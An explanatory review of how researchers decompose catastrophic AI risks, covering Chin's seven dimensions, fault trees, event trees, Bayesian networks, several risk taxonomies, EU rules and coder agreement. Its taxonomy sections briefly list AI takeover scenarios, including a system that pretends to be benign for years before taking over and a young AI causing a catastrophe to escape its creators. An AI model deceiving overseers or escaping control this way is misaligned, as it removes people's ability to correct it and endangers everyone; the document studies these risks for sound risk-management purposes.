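# Describing catastrophic AI risks by dimensions and causal pathways

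## What does it mean to split a catastrophic AI risk into dimensions and pathways?

Catastrophic AI risks are risks of very widespread harm from artificial intelligence, such as millions of deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Terrorists might use an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Criminals or states might use one to attack power and water systems. A very capable AI system might escape the control of the people who run it. Societies might also gradually give such systems so much control that people no longer have a say in decisions.

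None of these catastrophes has happened, and analysts can't measure anything as general as "AI could cause a catastrophe." So they break the risks into parts, which they call decomposition. They can describe a risk by features that every risk has, called dimensions, such as whether somebody intends the harm. The positions a risk can take on a dimension are its values. Or they can trace a risk pathway, the sequence of steps that leads from a source of danger to the harm.

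### One attack, described twice

When a criminal group uses an AI model to help attack a power grid, the harm is intentional. The danger comes from the model's ability to do what the group wants, not from a malfunction. One party acts, and the harm follows roughly a single line of cause and effect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes cyberattacks this way, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in almost the same way.

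The description is useful mainly because it shows that resemblance. If two risks both come from deliberate misuse, a measure against misuse should help with both. Chin lists checking who the customers are, detecting malicious use, and improving the model's security. An AI company can take these measures without knowing whether the next attacker will target a power grid or work on a virus.

To work out how the attack causes a blackout and who could have prevented it, an analyst needs to know the steps involved, not only that the attack is intentional and linear. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch such a chain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. A developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can produce convincing phishing schemes (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access). Someone adapts it for attacks, existing defences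 miss the new method, the attackers compromise critical infrastructure, and at worst the power grid fails over a wide area.

The chain shows where to intervene and which quantities to estimate. If defenders catch nine attacks in ten, the chain usually stops at that step, however persuasive the messages were. But it describes only one scenario, with a particular actor, target and circumstances, so studying it thoroughly teaches almost nothing about an epidemic.

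Whether the grid attack counts as a catastrophe depends on the threshold used. Chin's is something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and a regional blackout of a few days would surely fall short of that. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, California's Senate Bill 53 sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which a long blackout could easily exceed. Chin treats existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risks.

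### Risk, hazard and consequence

Chin divides each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is the outcome of that event. In the cyber case, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities, the event is the attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. The capability is a hazard, not yet a harm, because defenders can also use the model to search for weaknesses.

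Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used boats to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it on the Queen Elizabeth carries a small one because the ship has better safeguards. Safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes but never zero.

"Risk" has been harder to define. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), Kaplan recalled that the new Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to explain their own usage. Standards still differ. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad. The safety standard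 ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm, a definition that is more useful for catastrophes.

Kaplan and Garrick's own definition lies behind much of the later work on AI. To analyse a risk, they argued, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

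R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the power grid, one triplet might be a two-day regional blackout, its probability, and the damage it would cause. Another might be for a month-long national blackout, which is far less likely and far more damaging.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and the definition is most misleading for catastrophic risks. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths both work out at ten expected deaths, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick instead kept the full list of scenarios, with the probability and consequences of each. An analyst can sort this list by severity and, for each level of damage, add up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The result is a curve with the catastrophes at its far end. They also added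 a category called "other" for scenarios nobody has thought of, so that the analyst has to put a probability on what the list leaves out.

They used "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, not a count of past cases. If a basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, your confidence that a blind draw will give 632 or less is a probability of 0.632. Giving a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow's race means you are equally confident that it will win. People can use this definition to assign probabilities to events that have never occurred, but it doesn't make those probabilities accurate.

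### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from the outcome that analysts want to prevent, the "top event", and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose the top event is a long blackout. Both of its causes must happen, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate: attackers get into the grid operator's systems, and the operator fails to recover quickly. If, using invented numbers, the attackers have a 0.5 chance of getting in and recovery has an independent 0.4 chance of failing, the probability of the blackout is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Each further step that the attackers need lowers the probability. The chance of completing five independent steps, at 0.5 each, is about 0.03.

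There may also be a second way in, through one of the operator's suppliers, with a 0.4 chance of success. Either route will do, so an OR gate joins them. If the routes are independent, the attackers stay out only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They get in with a probability of 0.7. (Simple addition would give 0.9, because it counts twice the cases in which both routes work.)

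The tree gives the blackout a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Engineers can also use the tree without numbers to find its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. The two here are entry through the operator's own network plus failed recovery, and entry through the supplier plus failed recovery. Failed recovery is in both. Closing the supplier route completely would lower the probability of a blackout to 0.2, while halving the chance of failed recovery would lower it to 0.14.

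Analysts have to judge how finely to divide the causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) advises those who want a probability to stop at components for which they can obtain failure data. This advice is workable for a pump, but much less so for a step like "the group decides to attack".

An event tree runs the other way, from a starting event forwards through its possible consequences, and it branches wherever something may or may not happen. The phishing chain that Touzet and colleagues sketch is an event tree. With invented probabilities of 0.8 that someone adapts the model for attacks, 0.5 that defences then miss the new method, and 0.1 that the attackers go on to compromise the grid, the release of the model can end in four ways:

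| Path after release | Arithmetic | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts the model for attacks | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Someone adapts it, defences detect the attack | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Defences miss the attack, the grid holds | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Defences miss the attack, the grid fails | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.04 |

The four probabilities add up to 1 because the tree covers every combination of its own branches, and no others. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes how nuclear and aviation engineers combine the two kinds of tree. They lay out the sequence of an accident as an event tree, and use fault trees to find out how likely each safety system in it is to fail.

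The weakness in the blackout calculation was its assumption that neither step affects the other. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. For example, a better AI model might help the attackers both to get in and to do damage that takes longer to repair.

A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, can represent this. Suppose the three variables are whether the attackers' AI model is highly capable (a 0.5 chance), whether they get in, and whether recovery fails. The attackers get in with probability 0.8 if their model is highly capable and 0.2 if it isn't. Recovery fails with probability 0.7 against a highly capable model and 0.1 otherwise. The overall probabilities of getting in and of recovery failing are still 0.5 and 0.4. But the chance of both is now (0.5 × 0.8 ×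 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.29. Assuming independence gave 0.2, which understated the risk by almost a third.

New evidence can also change the network's probabilities. Suppose nine in ten highly capable models pass a certain test, only one in ten other models do, and the attackers' model passes. The chance that it is highly capable rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of the blackout rises from 0.29 to about 0.51. Jackson and colleagues see this updating and the explicit causal structure as the two main attractions of Bayesian networks. They also acknowledge drawbacks. The tables of probabilities can grow exponentially (a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 entries), experts struggle to supply well-calibrated figures, and a standard network has no loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

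### Category lists, capability evaluations and safety cases

People often use "risk assessment" for work that contains no pathway. The most common kind is a list of categories. One list that Chin reviews divides the risks of advanced AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The grid attack would go under malicious use, with no further analysis. A list helps people avoid overlooking whole classes of risk, but it doesn't describe a sequence of events or provide anywhere to put a probability.

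A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance how many security problems it solves. AI companies rely heavily on such tests. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk and not the risk itself, so a score should be an input to a risk model, not its result. A score does not measure harm, and it leaves out who would use the model, against which target, and how well defended that target is. In the blackout example, the test changed one variable, and the answer still depended on all the others.

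Safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context, are closely related to risk models. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write that a safety case is organized as an argument, with claims resting on sub-claims, while a risk model follows the order of events. They regard the two as complementary, since a company that claims to have estimated all the key hazards could offer a risk model as evidence.

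The distinction is less sharp in practice, because some researchers now attach probabilities to the claims in safety cases too. Touzet, Murray and several of Jackson's co-authors, who draw the distinction, work at SaferAI, an organisation that builds risk models, so they have some interest in showing that other methods are not enough. Still, their point about capability scores seems hard to dispute.

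### From rockets and reactors to AI

Fault trees originated in American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that someone calculated early in the Apollo project the probability of sending astronauts to the moon and returning them safely. The result was unacceptably low, and it discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. Nuclear engineers developed the method further, beginning with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

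Cybersecurity contributed ways to describe an attack as a series of stages. It also contributed the FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) framework, which splits cyber risk into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised Bayesian networks. Writing on existential risk contributed the subject itself, the idea that advanced AI might do harm on a scale that earlier technologies could not.

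That writing often left out the causal steps. Chin complains that people have mostly stated the danger in vague and *a priori* terms, without showing how AI systems would get from their present abilities to a catastrophe. The clearest case is the argument that a superintelligent AI would seize power. Its proponents typically present catastrophe as the default outcome, given some general premises about goals and intelligence, and do not spell out the physical route. They may be right that the conclusion doesn't depend on any particular route. But a regulator deciding where to put a safeguard needs a specific route, and so does anyone who wants to check the claim against evidence. European rules now ask developers to model such routes.

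These tools are harder to apply to AI. Engineers who draw a fault tree for a reactor know its parts and can list most of the ways those parts fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is not true of the most advanced AI systems, which people use for almost anything, in settings that no designer has specified. Much of the risk from AI may therefore fall into Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

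## Which dimensions have been proposed for describing these risks?

Describing a risk by its dimensions takes less knowledge than drawing a fault tree. An analyst can say that a risk is unintentional and involves many AI systems even if they can't list every way those systems might fail. Since 2015, researchers have proposed several sets of dimensions, some for the causes of a harm and others for the harm itself.

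Chin's proposed dimensions mostly describe causes. Chin took the idea partly from psychiatry, where fixed categories of illness often fit patients badly, so researchers also began describing patients on several dimensions. AI risks can be just as hard to put into a single category. Most of Chin's dimensions have only two values, though, so they work more like categories than scales.

### Chin's seven dimensions

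*Intent* separates misuse from accidents. Terrorists who use an AI model to help make a weapon intend the harm, while companies whose data centres add to climate change do not.

*Competency* is about whether an AI system does harm by succeeding at something people don't want, such as finding security holes for criminals, or by failing at something they do want, such as reading medical scans correctly. The system is competent in the first case and incompetent in the second.

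The *entity* dimension describes who or what acts, whether humans, an AI system, or both together. Cases range from a person who looks things up with a chatbot to an AI agent that plans and carries out an attack alone.

*Polarity* describes whether the harm comes from a single agent or from several agents interacting. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered in less than half an hour. Investigators found that one very large sale started the fall and high-frequency trading programs then drove it further, so no single program caused the crash.

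*Linearity* describes the shape of the path from cause to harm. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with tightly linked parts, small failures can combine in unforeseen ways and cause a disaster even if each part seems to work as intended. An example of a non-linear risk is a minor disruption in a highly optimised global supply chain, which might set off feedback loops that bring down the whole chain.

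*Reach* describes who is harmed. Chin calls harm internalized if it stays mainly with the people involved in an activity, and externalized if it falls on outsiders. For example, manufacturers and owners of refrigerators damaged the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons, and people who had nothing to do with those refrigerators got skin cancer.

*Order* separates direct effects from the effects of those effects. If AI puts very large numbers of people out of work, the unemployment is a first-order effect, and any political breakdown it causes is a second-order effect.

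The last three dimensions can vary separately, though they are easy to confuse. Pollution from a data centre, for example, is externalized because it harms outsiders, and first-order because it harms them directly. A crash caused directly by a feedback loop is non-linear and first-order.

Chin applies the dimensions to six risks:

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
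|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First-order |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First-order |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First-order |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalized | First-order |
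| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalized | First-order |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Second-order |

"Variable" means the dimension isn't central to the risk. Leading AI companies already test their models for abilities related to the first three risks. Chin added the other three because each has a different combination of values and because more people now regard them as credible catastrophes.

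In a sudden loss of control, an AI system quickly becomes far more capable than humans and takes over. In a gradual one, smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this gradual kind an accumulative risk. The environmental risk comes from data centre emissions, and the geopolitical risk is that a race to develop AI leads to war.

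Some entries in the table are debatable. It lists the reach of a biological attack as internalized, which is odd because most of the victims would have had no part in the attack. It also lists gradual loss of control as competent and first-order, but Chin marks both dimensions as variable when discussing that risk.

### From values to measures

Chin attaches measures to most of the values. The measures for intentional risks include regulating AI models as dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, along with the customer checks and detection of malicious use mentioned earlier. Chin recommends capability evaluations for competent systems and traditional risk management for linear risks. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look not only for parts that break but also for unsafe commands and missing feedback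 between the parts of a system, including its human operators. The single-agent, internalized and first-order values have no measures of their own.

Some risks aren't in the table. For example, suppose electricity companies across a continent let AI systems balance supply and demand. During a heatwave unlike anything in their training data, the systems misjudge demand. Each reacts to the others' mistakes, and blackouts spread from country to country and last for weeks.

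Nobody intends this, so Chin's measures are better accountability and analysis of what caused earlier AI failures. The systems fail at their job, so the risk is classed as incompetent, and the measure for incompetent risks is to create trustworthy AI. None of Chin's own six risks is classed this way. If the systems act alone, the entity is AI, and Chin suggests making AI agents' activities more visible, setting rules for their use, and developing AI that doesn't act as an agent. If engineers approve each decision, the entity is humans and AI together, and the companies need a framework for how the two should collaborate.

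Several systems interact, so the risk is multi-agent, and someone should map which systems affect which. Their mistakes amplify each other, so the risk is also non-linear. Non-linear risks call for STPA and for regulators to focus on the structural constraints and dependencies that prevent harm. One such constraint might require each country to be able to disconnect its grid from its neighbours'. Households had no say in the use of AI, so the harm is externalized. Chin's measures for externalized harm include assessing the impact on outsiders and designing incentives, such as making the electricity companies pay for damage they cause to others.

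A blackout is a first-order effect. If it stops the water pumps and hospitals run out of clean water, the shortage is a second-order effect. The measure for second-order effects is to study how AI systems affect people in real use as well as in tests.

Criminals who attacked the same grid could cause an equally long blackout, but much of this list would do little to stop them. Checking customers would do nothing about the heatwave blackout, since the electricity companies are legitimate customers. Similar blackouts can therefore need different measures, which is a good reason to describe causes. The measures also vary in quality. STPA is a specific procedure that engineers can carry out, while "create trustworthy AI" mostly restates the problem.

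### Earlier schemes based on causes

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, set out to answer one question: how did an AI system become dangerous? In films, robots become self-aware and rebel, which he considered probably the least likely route. He sorted the alternatives by timing, before or after deployment, and by cause. Three kinds of cause are external to the system: deliberate action, mistakes and the environment. The fourth is internal, when the system changes itself. This gives eight cells, each with its own examples:

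| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A saboteur alters the software | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | Researchers obtain a complete AI system from an unknown source, such as an extraterrestrial signal | A system improves itself and stops following its built-in rules |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the goal of a system for curing cancer, so that it tries to cause cancer | A user gives a badly thought-out command | A cosmic ray changes a single bit in the hardware | A system pretends to be benign for years, then takes over |

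Most AI safety research at the time was about mistakes in design. Yampolskiy used the table to argue that deliberate malice was the more important problem, because a malicious designer can build in all the other faults. He also thought the possibility of malice answered sceptics who say the dangers of AI are side effects that may never appear, since that objection doesn't apply to a system somebody made dangerous on purpose. He admitted that most problems could go in more than one cell, and that the distinction between "before" and "after" deployment means little for a system that keeps changing itself.

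Three years later, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* used different dimensions: how powerful the AI system is and whose agency is behind the catastrophe. They defined "catastrophe" as human extinction or the end of civilisation, a higher threshold than Chin's.

They chose power and agency for practical reasons. AI systems tend to become more powerful with time, so the level of power at which a risk appears gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare. Agency shows whether prevention should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI system itself. Under human agency, for instance, they separate errors and terrorism from "rational" risk-taking, as when a scientist carries out a dangerous experiment that would bring fame if it succeeded. An arms race, by contrast, arises from the interaction of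 many agents, each of which may be behaving rationally, so regulating any one of them wouldn't prevent it.

The levels run from narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, through young AI, which is somewhat more capable than humans and can improve itself, to mature AI, which has taken over the world. When Turchin and Denkenberger combined the levels with the types of agency, they found risks that they thought other researchers had neglected. For example, bioterrorists might use narrow AI, or a young AI might fight for its own survival, perhaps by causing a catastrophe to escape from its creators.

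Their levels depend on a particular forecast, in which one AI system improves itself until it dominates the world. Today's general-purpose models are hard to place on those levels. They clearly aren't narrow, but it is debatable whether they are "young".

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers risks from existing frameworks into one database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) so that the frameworks can be compared. They are hard to compare because people who write about AI risks often use one term for several things. "Privacy risk", for example, can mean that a model leaks personal data from its training material or that a government watches its citizens. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

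They classify the causes of each risk by three dimensions, adapted from Yampolskiy's:

- Entity: a human, an AI system, or other
- Intent: intentional, unintentional, or other
- Timing: before deployment, after deployment, or other

Slattery and colleagues define intentional harm as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. An AI system can therefore cause harm intentionally without malice, if its plan for reaching a goal predictably hurts people. They could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way. Most of the others came with too little information or didn't meet their definition of a risk.

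The "other" values cover unclear cases and harms that come from humans and AI systems interacting. About 21% of the classified risks fell into this group, so assigning each risk to either a human or an AI system would have misrepresented a good part of the literature. Unlike Chin's polarity, the three dimensions don't record whether several AI systems were involved. Multi-agent risks appeared in only 7% of the source frameworks.

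These schemes can assign the same event to different causes. Slattery and colleagues would presumably classify the heatwave blackout as caused unintentionally by AI after deployment. Turchin and Denkenberger count low-level technical faults as human error, because the programmers or operators are to blame.

### Schemes that describe the harm

To measure how bad a blackout would be, analysts need a separate set of dimensions that describe harm. Chin cites a list that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up in 2023 as groundwork for defining an AI incident. It has eleven features of harm, including severity, geographic scale, reversibility, timeframe, and whether the harm recurs.

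Some schemes reduce the harm to a single level. Turchin and Denkenberger proposed a scale for the size of global catastrophic and existential risks, similar to the colour-coded one for asteroids. They objected to the usual practice of giving a probability, such as a 10% chance that nuclear war will exterminate humanity. They argued that the probabilities of the worst risks are hard to measure and leave out other aspects of the risk.

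The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a more detailed scale to find out which risks matter most. In a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds with feedback, 272 experts estimated how likely each level of severity was for each of 24 risks, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They considered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, damage to infrastructure, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy.

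The ten areas let the experts consider harms that a death toll would miss, but they also make "catastrophic" a very broad term, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something intangible such as the collapse of democratic norms. The costliest hurricanes have caused more than $100 billion in damage but far fewer than a million deaths. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took additional measures. That is alarming, but a catastrophic outcome in this sense need not involve several million deaths, which is roughly Chin's threshold.

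European regulators describe harm to decide which risks AI companies have to assess. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary but gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The code is about "systemic" risks, which have three essential characteristics. They are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, they have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale from developers to the businesses and people who use their models. Six further characteristics contribute to making a risk systemic:

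- It grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks.
- Its effects are permanent or very hard to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

"Reach" here is about how widely a model spreads, whereas in Chin's scheme it is about who suffers.

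The heatwave blackout has several of these characteristics. It would happen quickly and disrupt water supplies and hospitals, and repairs might take months. But it would result from a model's failure, which better models might make less likely. It would therefore be hard to show that the risk grows with capabilities, or even that it is specific to the most advanced models, which is an essential characteristic. The criteria fit dangerous abilities better than incompetence, but developers shouldn't ignore such failures, because the European Commission lists unreliable performance among the possible sources of systemic risk.

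The code also names four systemic risks that every signatory has to consider. Three of them, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, correspond to rows in Chin's table. The table has no row for the fourth, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

### What each kind leaves out

Most of the schemes lean heavily towards either causes or harms:

| Scheme | Features of the cause | Features of the harm |
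|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Timing, cause | None |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | AI level, agency | None |
| Slattery and colleagues | Entity, intent, timing | Seven domains, such as privacy and misinformation |
| Chin | Intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity | Reach, order |
| European Commission | Link to capabilities, reach of the model, few actors needed | Size and spread of the impact, speed, chain reactions, reversibility |
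| OECD | None | Eleven features, such as severity and reversibility |
| MIT AI Risk Repository survey | None | Severity in ten areas |

The division between causes and effects isn't perfect. For example, Slattery and colleagues intended their seven domains to classify risks by their effects, but one domain, "malicious actors & misuse", is a cause.

Classifying risks only by their causes doesn't separate minor harms from disasters. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that Yampolskiy's scheme covers every path to a dangerous system, however unlikely or minor the harm. One of his cells contains both an AI system that takes over the world and IBM's question-answering system Watson, which learned to swear from bad data. Turchin and Denkenberger avoided this problem by including only risks that could end civilisation, and Chin by starting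 from six risks that people already regard as potentially catastrophic. Both schemes use severity to choose which risks to include, but not to classify them.

Describing only harms gives no guidance on prevention. The criminal attack and the heatwave failure could be equally severe, fast and hard to reverse, so they might look identical on the OECD's list or the survey's scale. Yet a company that had prepared for one could be defenceless against the other.

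Under the European Commission's rules for reporting accidents, developers can describe the outcome first and the root causes in a later report. A developer that finds its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure has two days to report it. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines depend mostly on what happened, whether or not anyone intended it. This order makes sense because the authorities need to know the scale of a disaster before anyone has worked out its cause, though they also need to know the cause to prevent another.

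Analysts can also use both kinds of dimension before anything has happened. Chin drew on a 2024 scheme by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues that has one set of dimensions for the sources of risk and another for harm. An analyst could combine the two to describe the heatwave blackout as an unintentional failure of several interacting systems that would spread quickly and take months to repair. This description covers the causes and the damage but omits the probability, which Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk also requires.

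## Do the dimensions separate the risks, and would two analysts fill in the table alike?

A company could use Chin's table to decide which safety measures it needs. That works only if risks that need different measures get different rows, the columns cover what matters for the decision, and two people who fill in the table separately get much the same answers.

### Telling the risks apart

Six of the dimensions have two values and the entity dimension has three, which makes 2⁶ × 3 = 192 possible profiles. Chin's six risks all have different profiles, but CBRN weapons and cyber offence differ only in the entity, which is "humans" for CBRN and "variable" for cyber offence. Since "variable" can include humans, a cyberattack by a criminal group has the same profile as a biological attack by terrorists.

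Nine of the 42 cells are marked "variable", and the word seems to have two meanings. Chin defines it as meaning that the dimension isn't central to the risk. That fits the competency column for environmental risk, because a data centre's emissions don't depend on whether its models work well. It doesn't fit cyber offence, where "variable" means that any of the three values is possible, since Chin explains that AI systems could in theory carry out a cyberattack without any human involvement.

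If the entity is irrelevant, a risk manager can ignore that column. But if the attacker could be a human, an AI system or both together, the manager needs measures for every case, from capability evaluations to tools that make AI agents' activities visible. Chin could avoid the confusion by using a different word for each meaning, such as "irrelevant" and "any".

If "variable" always means that any value is possible, 13 of the 15 pairs formed by the six risks clearly differ on at least one dimension. The exceptions are CBRN with cyber offence, and cyber offence with sudden loss of control. The first overlap hardly matters, since measures against misuse help with both risks. The overlap between cyber offence and sudden loss of control is harder to defend. For sudden loss of control, Chin mainly recommends halting development when models come close to dangerous levels of automated research.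 Checking customers, which helps against criminals, would do little about a system that acts on its own.

Chin acknowledges that risks with similar profiles can come about in very different ways. One example is AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian government, which Chin considers similar to CBRN attacks in its dimensions. An AI company might refuse to serve a terrorist group, but the government could be a legitimate customer or build the system itself.

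### Where analysts could disagree

Chin, the paper's only author, reports no test in which other people filled in the table. In the September 2025 version, the table also contradicts the text on gradual loss of control. The table gives definite values for its competency and order, but the text describes both as "variable".

This may be a simple slip, but the right entry isn't obvious. In Chin's example, AI systems replace human workers until people can no longer afford what they need to survive, and humans lose their autonomy. Chin counts political breakdown after mass unemployment as a second-order effect, so a loss of autonomy that follows mass unemployment should be one too. An analyst could therefore defend three different entries for this cell.

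The entries for reach are even more debatable. Internalized harm is meant to fall mainly on the people directly involved, so "internalized" is an odd entry for a biological attack. It is even odder for sudden loss of control, because Chin's example of that risk ends in human extinction, which would also kill people who had never used an AI system.

By the definition as written, "externalized" looks like the better answer for all six risks. A cyberattack on a power grid cuts power to households that the attackers may never have thought about, and people who avoid AI could still lose their jobs to it. Chin may count the targets of an attack as directly involved, or may reserve "externalized" for risks whose main feature is harm to outsiders.

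These disagreements affect how well the table separates the risks:

| Way of reading the table | Pairs that no dimension separates |
|---|---|
| "Variable" is a value of its own | None |
| "Variable" means any value is possible | CBRN and cyber offence; cyber offence and sudden loss of control |
| As above, and all six risks are externalized | Also sudden loss of control and environmental risk |
| As above, and gradual loss of control has "variable" competency and order | Also gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk |

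The seven dimensions separate some risks poorly. If an analyst changes only the reach assigned to sudden loss of control, the table no longer distinguishes an AI takeover from the carbon emissions of data centres.

### What the columns leave out

Speed would separate those two risks. Chin describes environmental harm as a continuous process with no single triggering event, and a takeover as something that could happen too fast for people to prepare. The table has no column for speed, severity, probability or reversibility, although Chin cites other schemes that include speed, severity and reversibility.

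The table omits severity and probability, so a government couldn't use it to rank the six risks or choose two to fund. It also doesn't show how one risk can lead to another. Chin gives an example that would combine several rows, in which an AI race ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to attack another country's autonomous weapons.

Chin acknowledges most of this, noting among the paper's limitations that the choice of dimensions is subjective, that other useful ones may exist, that the six risks are not exhaustive, and that the work doesn't estimate probability or severity.

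If the missing columns were added, people might fill them in even less consistently than the existing ones. For *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps people think about harms while they design AI applications, seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of 895 possible harms on a four-point scale, with three raters per harm. Their agreement averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, even though near misses earned partial credit. The raters worked from statements as brief as "this harm is severe", so clearer definitions might have helped. Still, a ranking based on such ratings would depend heavily on who did the rating.

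### How much coders agree

The usual measure of agreement between two people is Cohen's kappa. *SoK* (2026), which classifies the factors that influence responses to cybersecurity incidents, gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two analysts agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction for chance matters when one value is much more common than the others. Five of the six risks in Chin's table are first-order. Suppose two analysts each mark five risks as first-order and one as second-order, but disagree about which risk is second-order. They agree on four of the six risks, or 67%, but they would agree on 72% by chance (5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6). Kappa is therefore −0.2, which means their agreement is slightly worse than chance.

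The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies risks by entity, intent and timing, is a much larger test of whether people can use such dimensions. Three of its authors did the coding. Slattery and colleagues report that each risk had one coder, who discussed it with the team where relevant. The coders followed the wording of the original documents and tried not to guess what the writers had meant.

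Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can classify new risks reliably, and they call for such a test with coders from outside their team. The agreement figures in their paper, 91% and 100%, are for which documents to include, not how to code the risks.

Their "other" value has the same problem as Chin's "variable". For timing, it covers risks that arise both before and after deployment as well as risks for which the source gives no clear time. An analyst who sees "other" can't tell whether the risk is mixed or the source was vague. Reviewers chose "other" for 25% of the risks on timing and about 30% on intent.

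The closest thing to the missing test is *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same three dimensions to 2,285 AI incidents from news reports. Two experts labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. Each dimension had only two values, so nobody could answer "other". The experts also labelled each incident's subject and its level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Their kappa was 0.74, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

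That figure probably overstates how consistently analysts would apply the dimensions. A language model drafted the labels before the experts reviewed them, so two experts could agree just because neither changed the draft. Zhang and colleagues also report only one kappa for the whole exercise, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed less about intent than about timing.

They trained a language model on most of the expert labels and tested it on the rest. It matched the experts on timing for 93% of incidents, on entity for 82%, on intent for 79%, and on the level of risk for only 51%. The timing score may be high mainly because newspapers rarely report on systems before deployment, so "after deployment" is a safe guess. A model's errors are not the same as disagreements between people, but intent and entity do seem harder to judge than timing.

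Catastrophic risks should be even harder to classify consistently than incidents in news reports, which have already happened and involve an identifiable system and outcome. Two analysts given the phrase "gradual loss of control" may imagine different events and so fill in the table differently, even if each classifies the imagined event correctly.

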